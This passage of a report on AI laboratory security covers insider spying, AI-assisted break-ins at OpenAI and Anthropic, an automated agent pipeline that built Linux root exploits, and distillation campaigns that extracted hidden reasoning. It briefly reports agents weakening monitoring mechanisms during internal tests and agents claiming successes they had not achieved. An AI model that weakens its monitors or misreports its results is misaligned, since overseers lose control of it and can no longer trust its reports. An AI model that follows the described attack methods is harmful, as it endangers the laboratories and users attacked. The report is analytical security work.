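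Codewords and formal clearance for each project belong to ISL3, and biometric locks to ISL4. Having these measures does not put OpenAI at either level, because each level also requires all the measures below it, and one open repository or chat channel can expose information that several tents are meant to protect.

Labs train staff to recognise approaches from spies, which access controls cannot stop. People familiar with OpenAI's sessions described one scenario to the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, in which a friendly parent at a playground keeps asking an employee about work and turns out to be a spy. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens when working on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. It also warns them about agents who offer sex or romance. Anthropic and Google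 give their employees similar warnings.

Screening is less developed. Ordinary commercial checks cover little more than criminal records and past jobs. A government clearance also examines a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and a false answer can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues want laboratories to be able to use some of these checks on staff with access to weights or new methods, and to repeat them over time. They cite North Korean operatives who have used stolen identities to get American technology jobs, a fraud that a criminal records check may not detect.

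Gekker and colleagues report that their interviewees and workshop participants ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. They also warn that heavy restrictions on staff can slow research and put off the best candidates.

The Alfozan case suggests one limit of such checks. Clearance investigators would certainly have asked about contacts with a foreign government, but according to Antena 3 some of his were public. The Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and he had hosted a round table attended by the Saudi communications minister. Many honest engineers who were born abroad have some contact with officials in their home countries. A check can reveal such contacts, but someone still has to decide which matter.

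### Whether insider-risk programmes work

An insider-risk programme combines vetting, monitoring, training and exit procedures. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much such programmes reduce theft at AI laboratories. A company can count the people it catches, but not those it misses or those who decide not to try. After Alfozan's arrest, the head of a security consultancy told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means half a dozen more are still there. He may be right, but he gave no evidence for the ratio.

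Governments have used the strictest version for decades, and some cleared staff have still spied for years. Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than twenty years. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, worked for Cuba for about sixteen years, out of conviction rather than for money. In 2023 the authorities arrested American sailors for passing information to China in return for bribes.

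Such cases show that vetting sometimes fails, but not how often, because nobody knows how many spies it has turned away or deterred. They also show how long a vetted insider can go undetected. Slow detection is a bigger problem for AI than for many other secrets, since an AI insight may be valuable for only a few months or years, and a programme that catches a thief after a decade does nothing to protect it.

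Software that looks for unusual behaviour, which RAND includes at ISL3, has to find very few guilty people among many innocent ones. Suppose a company has 2,800 employees and ten of them are spies, roughly the rate implied by Dean's workshop. A system that flags 80 per cent of spies and 2 per cent of honest employees would flag eight spies and about 56 honest people, so only one suspect in eight would be guilty. If the company had a single spy, only one suspect in about 70 would be guilty. The security team would have to investigate dozens of honest employees discreetly enough that they did not resign. These error rates are invented, but the difficulty is general.

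Software of this kind did not supply the decisive clue in either of the two best-documented cases. Google searched Ding's records after learning of his activities in Beijing. In the Alfozan case, according to Antena 3, a routine room check turned up the recorder. By then the suspect had allegedly been asking a company AI tool about meetings since mid-August. Two cases are too few to rank detection methods, but they support cheap, fairly old-fashioned measures such as inspecting rooms, keeping records for a long time, and asking what people do outside the company. In 2024 John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, recommended the equally simple step of listing the company's secrets and everyone who can reach them.

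Limiting access is more likely to work than trying to identify spies, because it does not depend on judging anyone's loyalty. A researcher who has never seen a training recipe cannot reveal it, whether by spying, talking carelessly or being hacked.

### People who change jobs

Most researchers who take insights to another company are probably changing jobs, not spying. Dean forecast that at the end of 2025, ten of the 1,500 staff who knew the leading company's main insights would be spies or coerced. If one in ten of the 1,500 left each year, 150 people would take much of that knowledge with them, and many would go to competitors. The turnover rate is an assumption, but departures would outnumber spies even if it were much lower.

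A spy can do more harm than a typical departing employee, because the spy can take documents and report every month, while a former employee knows only about work done before they left. But the former employee can explain the idea properly, help the new employer put it into practice and say which attempts failed, which may save the new team months of experiments.

The law mainly helps laboratories protect documents. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and Elon Musk's xAI has made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI, according to Mint. Trade-secret law can also cover what someone remembers, but a court would have to distinguish the secret from the general skills that employees may use in a new job. California, where several leading laboratories are based, generally does not enforce contracts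 that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include former employees among the risks that even the weakest attackers can exploit, partly because people who leave may not realise that something they know is a secret. They suggest exit interviews, confidentiality agreements and reminders of the consequences. These may prevent careless disclosures, but former employees will still remember what they learned. Vetting does not help either, since a loyal American citizen with no debts may accept a better offer from a nearby competitor.

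A laboratory can pay people enough to stay, which gets expensive when rivals do the same. It can also compartmentalise research to limit what each departing employee knows. A rival would then have to hire from several teams to reassemble a whole method. That takes longer and costs more than hiring one person, but it is legal if the recruits bring no files and reveal no specific trade secrets.

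## AI as attacker and defender of the laboratories

A thief with nobody inside a laboratory can look for a flaw in the software the laboratory uses. Finding one used to take rare skill and a lot of time, and the shortage of both protected many companies with insecure systems. AI models can now do much of the searching, both for thieves and for laboratories trying to find and repair the flaws first, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

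### The case for each side

AI lets attackers search software for flaws with little effort. Anthropic reported that many of the flaws its Mythos Preview model found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, scanned 3,915 open-source projects with an automated AI system and counted 14,090 new flaws, between three and four per project. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such flaws, and many of them may be minor, but an attacker needs only a few serious ones.

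AI lets a small team attack many targets at once. In 2025 Anthropic said that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, at times sending several requests a second. Only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025).

AI also lets attackers read what they steal much faster. If a thief copied 100 million words of internal messages and documents, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years, to finish. The archive comes to about 133 million tokens, so an AI model could read it for $133 at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, and many copies working in parallel could finish within hours.

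According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, defenders have an advantage over attackers because they can let AI agents read their source code directly and can use frontier models before attackers have open-weight models of similar ability. Defenders can also change the software, and once they repair a flaw, the attacker's work in finding it is wasted.

The second advantage is temporary. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that in 2026 the company began releasing its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies have since published open-weight models with such capabilities. One Chinese model, GLM-5.3, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, according to TechSpot (2026).

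The most capable models are improving quickly at attacks that need many steps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's flagship with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated scenarios where a model has to plan an attack, carry it out and recover from its own failures, average success rose from 27 to 59 per cent. In a separate test on real software and hardware, success on the hard tasks rose from 17 to 39 per cent, but neither model solved any task in the top category, "elite". Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could break into a defended laboratory, unless the simulation included people watching for intruders.

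### The Hacktron and Cathedral break-ins

In 2026, two small security companies with no state backing broke into leading laboratories as part of bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws.

Hacktron AI's three researchers began examining OpenAI's public forum, which runs on another company's software, on 23 July. They first used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which was not good enough to build a working attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* reports that they succeeded with its help. Within 72 hours of starting, they controlled several employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The AI cost them less than $3,000.

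One of the Codex accounts was connected to OpenAI's private code. The researchers proposed a change to that code to prove they had access, then stopped. They say they did not read or download any source code, and OpenAI found only "limited reads" of information about its private repositories, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side in about 14 hours and paid them $6,500.

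Cathedral Systems, a company only months old, got into some of Anthropic's systems and reported it in early October. Its AI agents took less than 12 hours to get in through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from outside suppliers.

The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirms access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It says that Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, that its own monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and that it cut off access the same day (TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*). It also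 accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of failing to disclose everything it did, as the bounty rules require. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to a minimum.

Anthropic and Cathedral each have an interest in their own version. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, while Cathedral sells AI security services to the American government and, as Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out, an alarming report is good advertising for it. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and said that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because personnel and IT systems can hold sensitive conversations about research without holding any model weights.

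Hacktron's experience is better evidence than Cathedral's that AI made the difference, because the same people failed with one model and succeeded with its successor. Cathedral's staff spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before the company switched to using agents and to attacking the suppliers' products, so the agents may have succeeded partly because they had an easier target.

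Both break-ins somewhat weaken the argument that defenders have the advantage. A laboratory cannot inspect or repair a supplier's private source code. OpenAI also had no head start over Hacktron, whose researchers used a model from one of OpenAI's rivals within days of its public release. But the break-ins are weak evidence of how well the weights are protected, because both teams stopped early or say they limited themselves. A real thief would have kept going, at a growing risk of discovery.

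### 948 ways to take over a Linux machine

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI tested how far a search for flaws could be automated. It chose the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's cloud infrastructure, and used a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages:

1. One group of AI agents picked out the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach, about 7 per cent of more than 40 million lines.
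2. A second group read those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on isolated machines. They reproduced 1,724 of them, or 75 per cent, in 30 hours.
4. Further agents wrote exploits, programs that make use of a flaw. They produced 1,169 that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Some relied on the same flaw, so these came to 948 distinct flaws.
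5. The system drafted a patch for each flaw, and human researchers review every patch before sending it to the people who maintain Linux.

The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per flaw. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI*, which is about $3,100 each. If the two runs were comparable, the cost per flaw fell by almost 60 per cent in three months. The larger number found in October also suggests that many flaws remained undiscovered.

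OpenAI was measuring its own product, and it announced a new security model, GPT-6 Cyber, in the same week as the results. It did disclose that the agents claimed 200 successes in an early run, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check.

The system drafted patches for more than 948 flaws, which the Indian Express (2026) describes as "validated and patched". Ten days after the run began, the official kernel contained fixes for 61 of the 948, or about 6 per cent. Another 43 fixes were in staging, the step before inclusion in the official kernel, and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299 more flaws. If these groups do not overlap, the other 545 flaws had reached none of these stages. Public discussion also helps attackers, who can read about a flaw before it is fixed.

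These exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. They would still matter to a laboratory, because an intruder who had taken over one junior employee's account could use them to control a whole server. That makes confidential computing more valuable, since it guards the weights against an intruder who controls the server.

### The delay between finding and fixing

Finding a flaw helps a defender only after the repair is running on the defender's machines. A published patch can even help attackers in the meantime, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software and work out what was wrong. The danger depends on how many flaws appear and how long each stays open after an attacker can use it:

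flaws open to attack at any time = new flaws per day × (days to install the fix − days an attacker needs to build an attack)

Suppose the makers of a laboratory's software publish fixes for ten serious flaws a month, and the laboratory takes 30 days to test and install each one. If attackers need more than 30 days after a fix is published to exploit the flaw, they can use none of the ten against the laboratory.

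| Serious flaws per month | Days to build an attack | Days to install the fix | Flaws open at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 30 | About 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 30 | About 19 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |

Installing fixes once a month was safe against slow attackers, but it leaves about ten openings when AI cuts the attackers' work to a day. If AI also doubles the number of flaws that people find, there are 19 openings. Installing each fix within two days removes nearly all the danger, but it gives the company less time to check that the fix doesn't break something.

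The timeline of Copy Fail, a real Linux flaw, resembles the bad rows of the table. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), someone reported the flaw to the Linux security team on 23 March, and a fix entered the official kernel nine days later. The flaw was publicly disclosed on 29 April. A working exploit was online within 24 hours, and attacks had been reported by 30 April. Anyone who installed the fix 30 days after disclosure would have been exposed to the exploit for about 29 days.

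Google's threat intelligence team counted 10,740 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in August 2026, more than double the 5,045 it counted in January. Some of this increase is good news, since disclosure usually comes with a fix or prompts one. But ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the team also warned that the number of flaws attackers were exploiting had risen similarly.

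Repair may be catching up with the discovery of flaws. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". Mozilla has patched all 81 serious flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in its Firefox browser. Mozilla controls Firefox and can send updates straight to users, whereas a Linux fix has to pass through the kernel's maintainers, the companies that package Linux and the owner of each machine.

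AI can also slow repair by producing incorrect reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a description of its programme for open-source software, says frontier models produce many false positives, which add to the backlog of already overworked maintainers. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits therefore check every security issue by hand before submitting it.

A company can also protect itself before a fix exists by turning off the vulnerable product. According to a Washington Post account relayed by Inc. Russia, Anthropic did this after Cathedral's report and restored the affected services only when the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the vulnerabilities. This works for a sales tool but would be much harder with the operating system that a training run depends on.

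### OpenAI's security sprints and bounties

OpenAI has tried to shorten the delay inside its own systems. It ran a security sprint as an emergency, involving more than 250 people across over 100 service areas. Its Codex agents sorted reports, tried to reproduce the flaws and wrote all the patches. OpenAI says staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, which is fast but also means at least 53 such issues had been open.

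Much of the work was sorting the findings, 37 per cent of which the agents identified as duplicates. The agents could reproduce only 19.5 per cent of findings on running software, compared with 75 per cent in the Linux test, partly because copies of a company's internal services are hard to set up. After that check, fewer than 1 per cent of the remaining findings were false alarms, and engineers had to withdraw about one fix in 190.

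OpenAI also found that some fixes its engineers had accepted into the code were not yet running everywhere, and it expanded its checks on live systems. It does not give the total number of flaws or the average time from discovery to a working repair, so outsiders cannot tell how much the delay has shrunk. Three people familiar with the company told Reuters that it had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models (The Indian Express). OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

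On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral's staff would join its next sprint and test its defences with OpenAI's own models. It also raised its bounties. According to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026), OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a main product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or about $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI had already raised the base maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, so the larger change is for more ordinary findings. In one of its worked examples, OpenAI pays $51,577 for a flaw that lets someone take over an account with a single click, about eight times what Hacktron received.

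Higher bounties should attract more honest researchers, particularly now that searching for flaws costs so little. They are unlikely to exceed what a foreign intelligence service would pay, but they don't need to, because the service loses a flaw if an honest researcher reports it first.

Defensive agents also give intruders a new target. An agent that can read all of a company's code and propose changes to it has the access a spy wants. Hacktron reached OpenAI's code through a coding assistant. The agents may also misbehave. KultureGeek reports that OpenAI's agents recently weakened some monitoring mechanisms during internal tests.

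### Software with a proof

A more ambitious hope is that AI will write software free of whole classes of flaws. Some programming languages already rule out most errors in how a program uses memory, a very common source of serious flaws. Formal verification goes further. Engineers specify exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it in every possible case, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tries.

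The method works on small programs. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. The proof took around 11 person-years, not counting the general tools the team built first. At the same rate, a proof for the 40 million lines of Linux would take about 50,000 person-years, and probably more, because the parts of a large system interact.

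AI could help prove that software does what it should. This work is unusually safe to delegate because a small checking program accepts or rejects each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But people still have to specify correctly what the software should do, and a proof of the wrong statement gives no protection. A proof also assumes that the hardware works as described, and it cannot stop an authorised employee from misusing a program that works correctly.

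The 2026 results on Linux, Firefox and OpenAI's own systems do not yet support the larger hope, because they come from finding and repairing flaws one at a time, with tests and human review to check the patches. A laboratory would sensibly begin with the few small programs that guard the weights, such as the one that loads them or the one that enforces the egress limit. Rewriting every product its sales staff use is a much more distant prospect, yet both break-ins came through ordinary software of that kind.

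### Which attackers and which secrets

AI increases what attackers in each of RAND's grades can do. Hacktron spent less money and time than RAND allows a lone professional hacker, though it had three people. A criminal syndicate's $1 million budget would cover nearly 800 Linux exploits at $1,279 each, if the syndicate could get a model as good as OpenAI's. The strongest states gain less from cheap searches for flaws, because they could already find flaws that nobody else knew. They may even lose, since defenders who fix hundreds of flaws will fix some that a state has been saving for later.

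In the next few years, AI will probably make insights easier to steal, but a developer that acts quickly may be able to make its weights harder to steal than they are now. It can restrict access to its weights to a few programs that it wrote itself, use the best available models to inspect those programs, and add a hardware limit that no software flaw can remove. Many of the systems that hold insights, such as messaging tools and coding assistants, come from suppliers that the developer does not control.

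## What a thief gains

If AI makes insights easier to steal and weights harder, it matters which would help a rival more, and that depends on what the rival could get without stealing. A developer that steals a model gains only the difference between that model and the best one it could have built, downloaded or rented at the time. If an equally good model is about to be released for free, the thief gains very little, even though the victim may have spent billions.

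### A stolen model against a free one

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so stolen weights are useful only as far as they beat the best of these. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose that the best open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones. For a developer already level with the open models, weights stolen today would be worth:

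14 points a year × 4/12 of a year ≈ 5 points

The advantage then shrinks, because open models keep improving and the stolen one does not. It falls to about two points after two months and disappears after four, unless the thief trains the model further or steals a newer one. A tight egress limit therefore looks more useful than it did when the only comparison was with training a model from scratch. If copying the weights took 231 days, a free model would have caught up with the stolen one more than three months before the transfer finished.

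The result depends heavily on the lag. Rosen and Covino put Chinese laboratories seven to eight months behind, which would make the weights worth eight or nine points. Single releases can suggest a much shorter lag. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) placed it roughly level with Anthropic's Fable 5, which had come out only the month before. But developers can tune a model to do well on published tests, so an open model that matches a closed one on an index may still be worse at unfamiliar work.

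The calculation also assumes that the thief takes a model the public can already use. If Kokotajlo is right that the public learns of new capabilities three to nine months late, a thief who took the newest internal model could be 7 to 13 months ahead of the open models, or about 8 to 15 points. Developers withhold some models' skills from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. An average over many tests is a poor measure of the value of one such skill. A thief with a four-month head start in finding software flaws could do a great deal of damage while defenders were still installing fixes.

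The thief also needs chips to run the weights. Running one copy of a 2-terabyte model takes about a dozen, and serving millions of people takes far more. A criminal gang could run a few copies, which might be all it wants. A state that hoped to use the model throughout its economy would soon run short of chips unless it already had large data centres.

Stolen weights are also ideal for training other models, because the thief can query the stolen model as much as their chips allow and read all of its reasoning, and no company can cut off access. The thief can also learn some of the methods used to build the model from its weights, so part of the benefit may last after newer models have overtaken it.

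### Methods that carry over to the next model

If better methods halve the necessary computing power every eight months, a year of improvements cuts it to about a third. A developer that was a year behind in methods and stole all the newer ones could therefore do with 100,000 chips what would otherwise take about 300,000. A developer only four months behind would multiply its effective computing power by 3^(4/12), or about 1.4.

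The value of stolen methods can be compared with that of stolen weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Better methods add a further threefold gain, so "effective compute" grows about 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, methods supply about 40 per cent of that growth (log 3 ÷ log 15). If the capability index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a year's stolen methods would give a follower with a fixed supply of chips about five months of frontier progress, or six points on the index.

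Stolen weights are worth about six points on the day of the theft, but the benefit of stolen methods lasts until the thief would have found them itself or something better replaces them. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief that stole this technique before researchers described it publicly in 2017 would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

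The assumption that a thief gains a full year's methods is generous. The thief would need spies in several teams, or one spy in a laboratory that doesn't restrict information between teams, as well as staff who can make the methods work on its own chips. The rate of three a year may also have changed since 2023. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

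DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows that good methods can reduce the computing power needed to train a model, but that developers still need a lot of hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power. The company said V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts have estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A small group with a stolen recipe for training a frontier model would have lacked the hardware to do the same.

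Small groups can use some other insights, though, such as techniques for improving a finished model or getting better work out of it, which cost little to apply. A terrorist group could combine one of these with an open-weight model without needing a data centre. A short description of the right technique might be more useful to such a group than model weights it would struggle to run.

### If AI speeds up AI research

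Automated research would raise the value of both kinds of theft. Suppose it doubled the pace at which methods improve, so that a year's progress was equivalent to having nine times the computing power instead of three, while the supply of chips grew as before. Each year, effective compute would then grow 45-fold and the index would rise by about 20 points instead of 14.

| What the thief takes | Gain at present rates | Gain if methods improve twice as fast |
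|---|---|---|
| Weights, when free models are 4 months behind | 5 points | 7 points |
| Weights, when free models are 8 months behind | 9 points | 13 points |
| The last 4 months' methods | 1.4 times the computing power | 2.1 times |
| The last 12 months' methods | 3 times | 9 times |

Automated research would probably change the lag too. If only the leader could automate its research, followers would fall further behind each month, and a theft would close a larger gap. If everyone could, the lag might stay the same, but a spy's report would be out of date sooner. At twice today's pace of research, a secret that arrived six months late would leave the thief as far behind as one that arrives a year late now.

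The table leaves out Aschenbrenner's greatest worry, that a stolen model could do research for the thief. Suppose the model doubled the thief's pace of research for the four months before an equally good free model appeared. The thief would complete eight months of research in four, and the extra progress would be worth as much as multiplying its computing power by about 1.4. It could keep that gain after the stolen model was out of date. Weights would then have the lasting value that methods have now, if the thief had enough chips to run many copies of the model and carry out the experiments they proposed.

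Followers may already have part of this advantage without stealing any weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation needs only the answers that a model gives to customers, and CNAS describes four uses for them. A developer can have the stronger model write new training examples for a weaker one, reveal the steps of its reasoning, or remove errors from existing data. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts at difficult problems. With a good grader, the weaker model can learn by trial and error without having to copy the stronger model's solutions.

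Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) was the first detailed public account of such attacks. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

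Anthropic said it had identified the three companies with high confidence from network addresses, account records and, in some cases, information from other firms. It did not publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation explains why China has advanced despite them. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the House select committee on China that month that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions.

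The White House took up the accusation in a warning issued in April, a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three firms that Anthropic had named. The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy rather than a supplement.

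The agencies list the models that each company allegedly used, and some of the details are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. It later updated both, so the agencies may have described several campaigns as one. Moonshot's list includes an OpenAI model with published weights, which anyone may download. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for what any particular model was trained on, but they do not show that the central charge is false.

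OpenAI disclosed the alleged Moonshot campaign to extract hidden reasoning, a model's private record of how it works through a task, on 30 September 2026 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), the activity began slowly on 1 July and reached 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had stopped it by 28 July, when the number of suspicious users was 15,000. The operators got the model to reproduce encrypted reasoning in readable form without breaking the encryption. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses in several companies' systems. OpenAI has since closed the weakness it described.

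OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but, as Johnson points out, gave no evidence. It also did not disclose how often the attempts succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The July peak of 16,000 requests was about a thousandth the size of the campaigns Anthropic had reported. Reasoning records are more useful to a developer than ordinary answers, but the activity was probably a small source of training data.

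### What the accused say

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on naturally occurring web pages and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. Because DeepSeek denied only intentional use, its statement is consistent with V3 having been trained on ChatGPT output that users had posted online, which any developer that collects web pages will pick up.

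China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry is right that the practice is common. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The American complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of use, and companies that publish their weights have much less reason to object when others learn from their models.

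### How much a student learns

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges with Claude totalled between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Fortune gives the price of output from the more recent Fable as $50 per million tokens. Even at that price, the exchanges would have cost between $7.5 million and $20 million, a small fraction of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. Distillation is therefore cheap if it replaces even a modest part of a developer's own work.

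CNAS compares Lambert's estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch thinks DeepSeek used for R1, and concludes that each company's share would be larger by "orders of magnitude". But an equal share would be only about 8 to 21 times as large, and the shares were far from equal. If all exchanges were about the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 would come to roughly 1.4 billion to 3.7 billion tokens, fewer than in R1's examples, and MiniMax's would come to well over 100 billion. These volumes, which cover only Claude, therefore support the charge of heavy reliance much better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

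The volume of material copied doesn't show how much a model learned from it. The clearest published comparison is in DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, where a small model improved far more by copying a much stronger one than by practising. DeepSeek trained two versions of an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The version trained by trial and error solved 47 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. The version trained on about 800,000 examples, including R1's answers, solved 72.6 per cent.

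An older result is less favourable to distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up its confident style and at first impressed the people who rated them, but they improved little on tasks that the examples did not cover. Together, the two studies suggest that distillation transfers particular skills well if the student already has a solid base and sees plenty of examples, but is a poor way to acquire the broad knowledge that a model gets from its main stage of training.

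Nobody has measured the effect of distillation on a leading Chinese model. CNAS explains that this would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the developer has. Comparing finished models does not settle the question. Chinese models come closest to American ones in subjects such as programming, which are easy to distil, but a company short of chips would concentrate on programming anyway because it earns money.

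CNAS relies on indirect evidence instead. It argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it were useless. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". This makes it likely that distillation helps a good deal, but not that Chinese companies would be far behind without it.

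A distiller also has to wait for the leader to release a model, so distillation can keep a follower close but rarely puts it ahead. Stolen weights add most when they come from models that a company keeps for its own use, because rivals cannot distil those. Limiting distillation would also make theft more attractive, because a rival that lost the cheaper source would gain more from the weights.

Developers will find distillation hard to stop. A request for a worked solution looks like any other customer's request until thousands of similar ones arrive. Resellers known in China as transfer stations pass requests on through changing accounts and mix them with ordinary traffic. CNAS reports that one of them, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts as a normal business expense. Cloud companies that sell access to Claude or GPT models may also promise not to show the developer their customers'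 prompts, so the developer can miss a campaign on their servers. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, though altering answers risks giving worse ones to honest customers.

### Publication and independent discovery

Rivals can also learn from what laboratories publish and from the products themselves. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and described its own method publicly. If the American agencies are right, distillation also contributed to R1. But anyone who tried o1 could already see that long reasoning was worth pursuing.

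Even a well-kept secret may not last, because other people are working on the same problem. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may know. GCHQ kept the method secret until 1997 and, as far as anyone knows, no spy stole it. But three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it, so GCHQ had it to itself for only four years.

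The more competitors there are, the sooner one of them is likely to rediscover a secret. Suppose that a competent laboratory would take 12 months on average to rediscover a given method, with the same chance of success each month. If six such laboratories worked independently, the first would find it after two months on average. If that laboratory published the method, the others would have it too. The six Chinese companies in the advisory compete with one another, and several publish their weights and methods, so any secret that one of them could find probably won't last long.

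Real laboratories differ from this model in both directions. They have read the same papers and often try the same things, so if one misses a method, all six may miss it. Some methods also show up only in experiments that need more chips than a follower has. These secrets would last longest and be the most valuable to steal, though a follower with too few chips to discover a method might also have too few to use it.

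### The time that spies saved the Soviet Union

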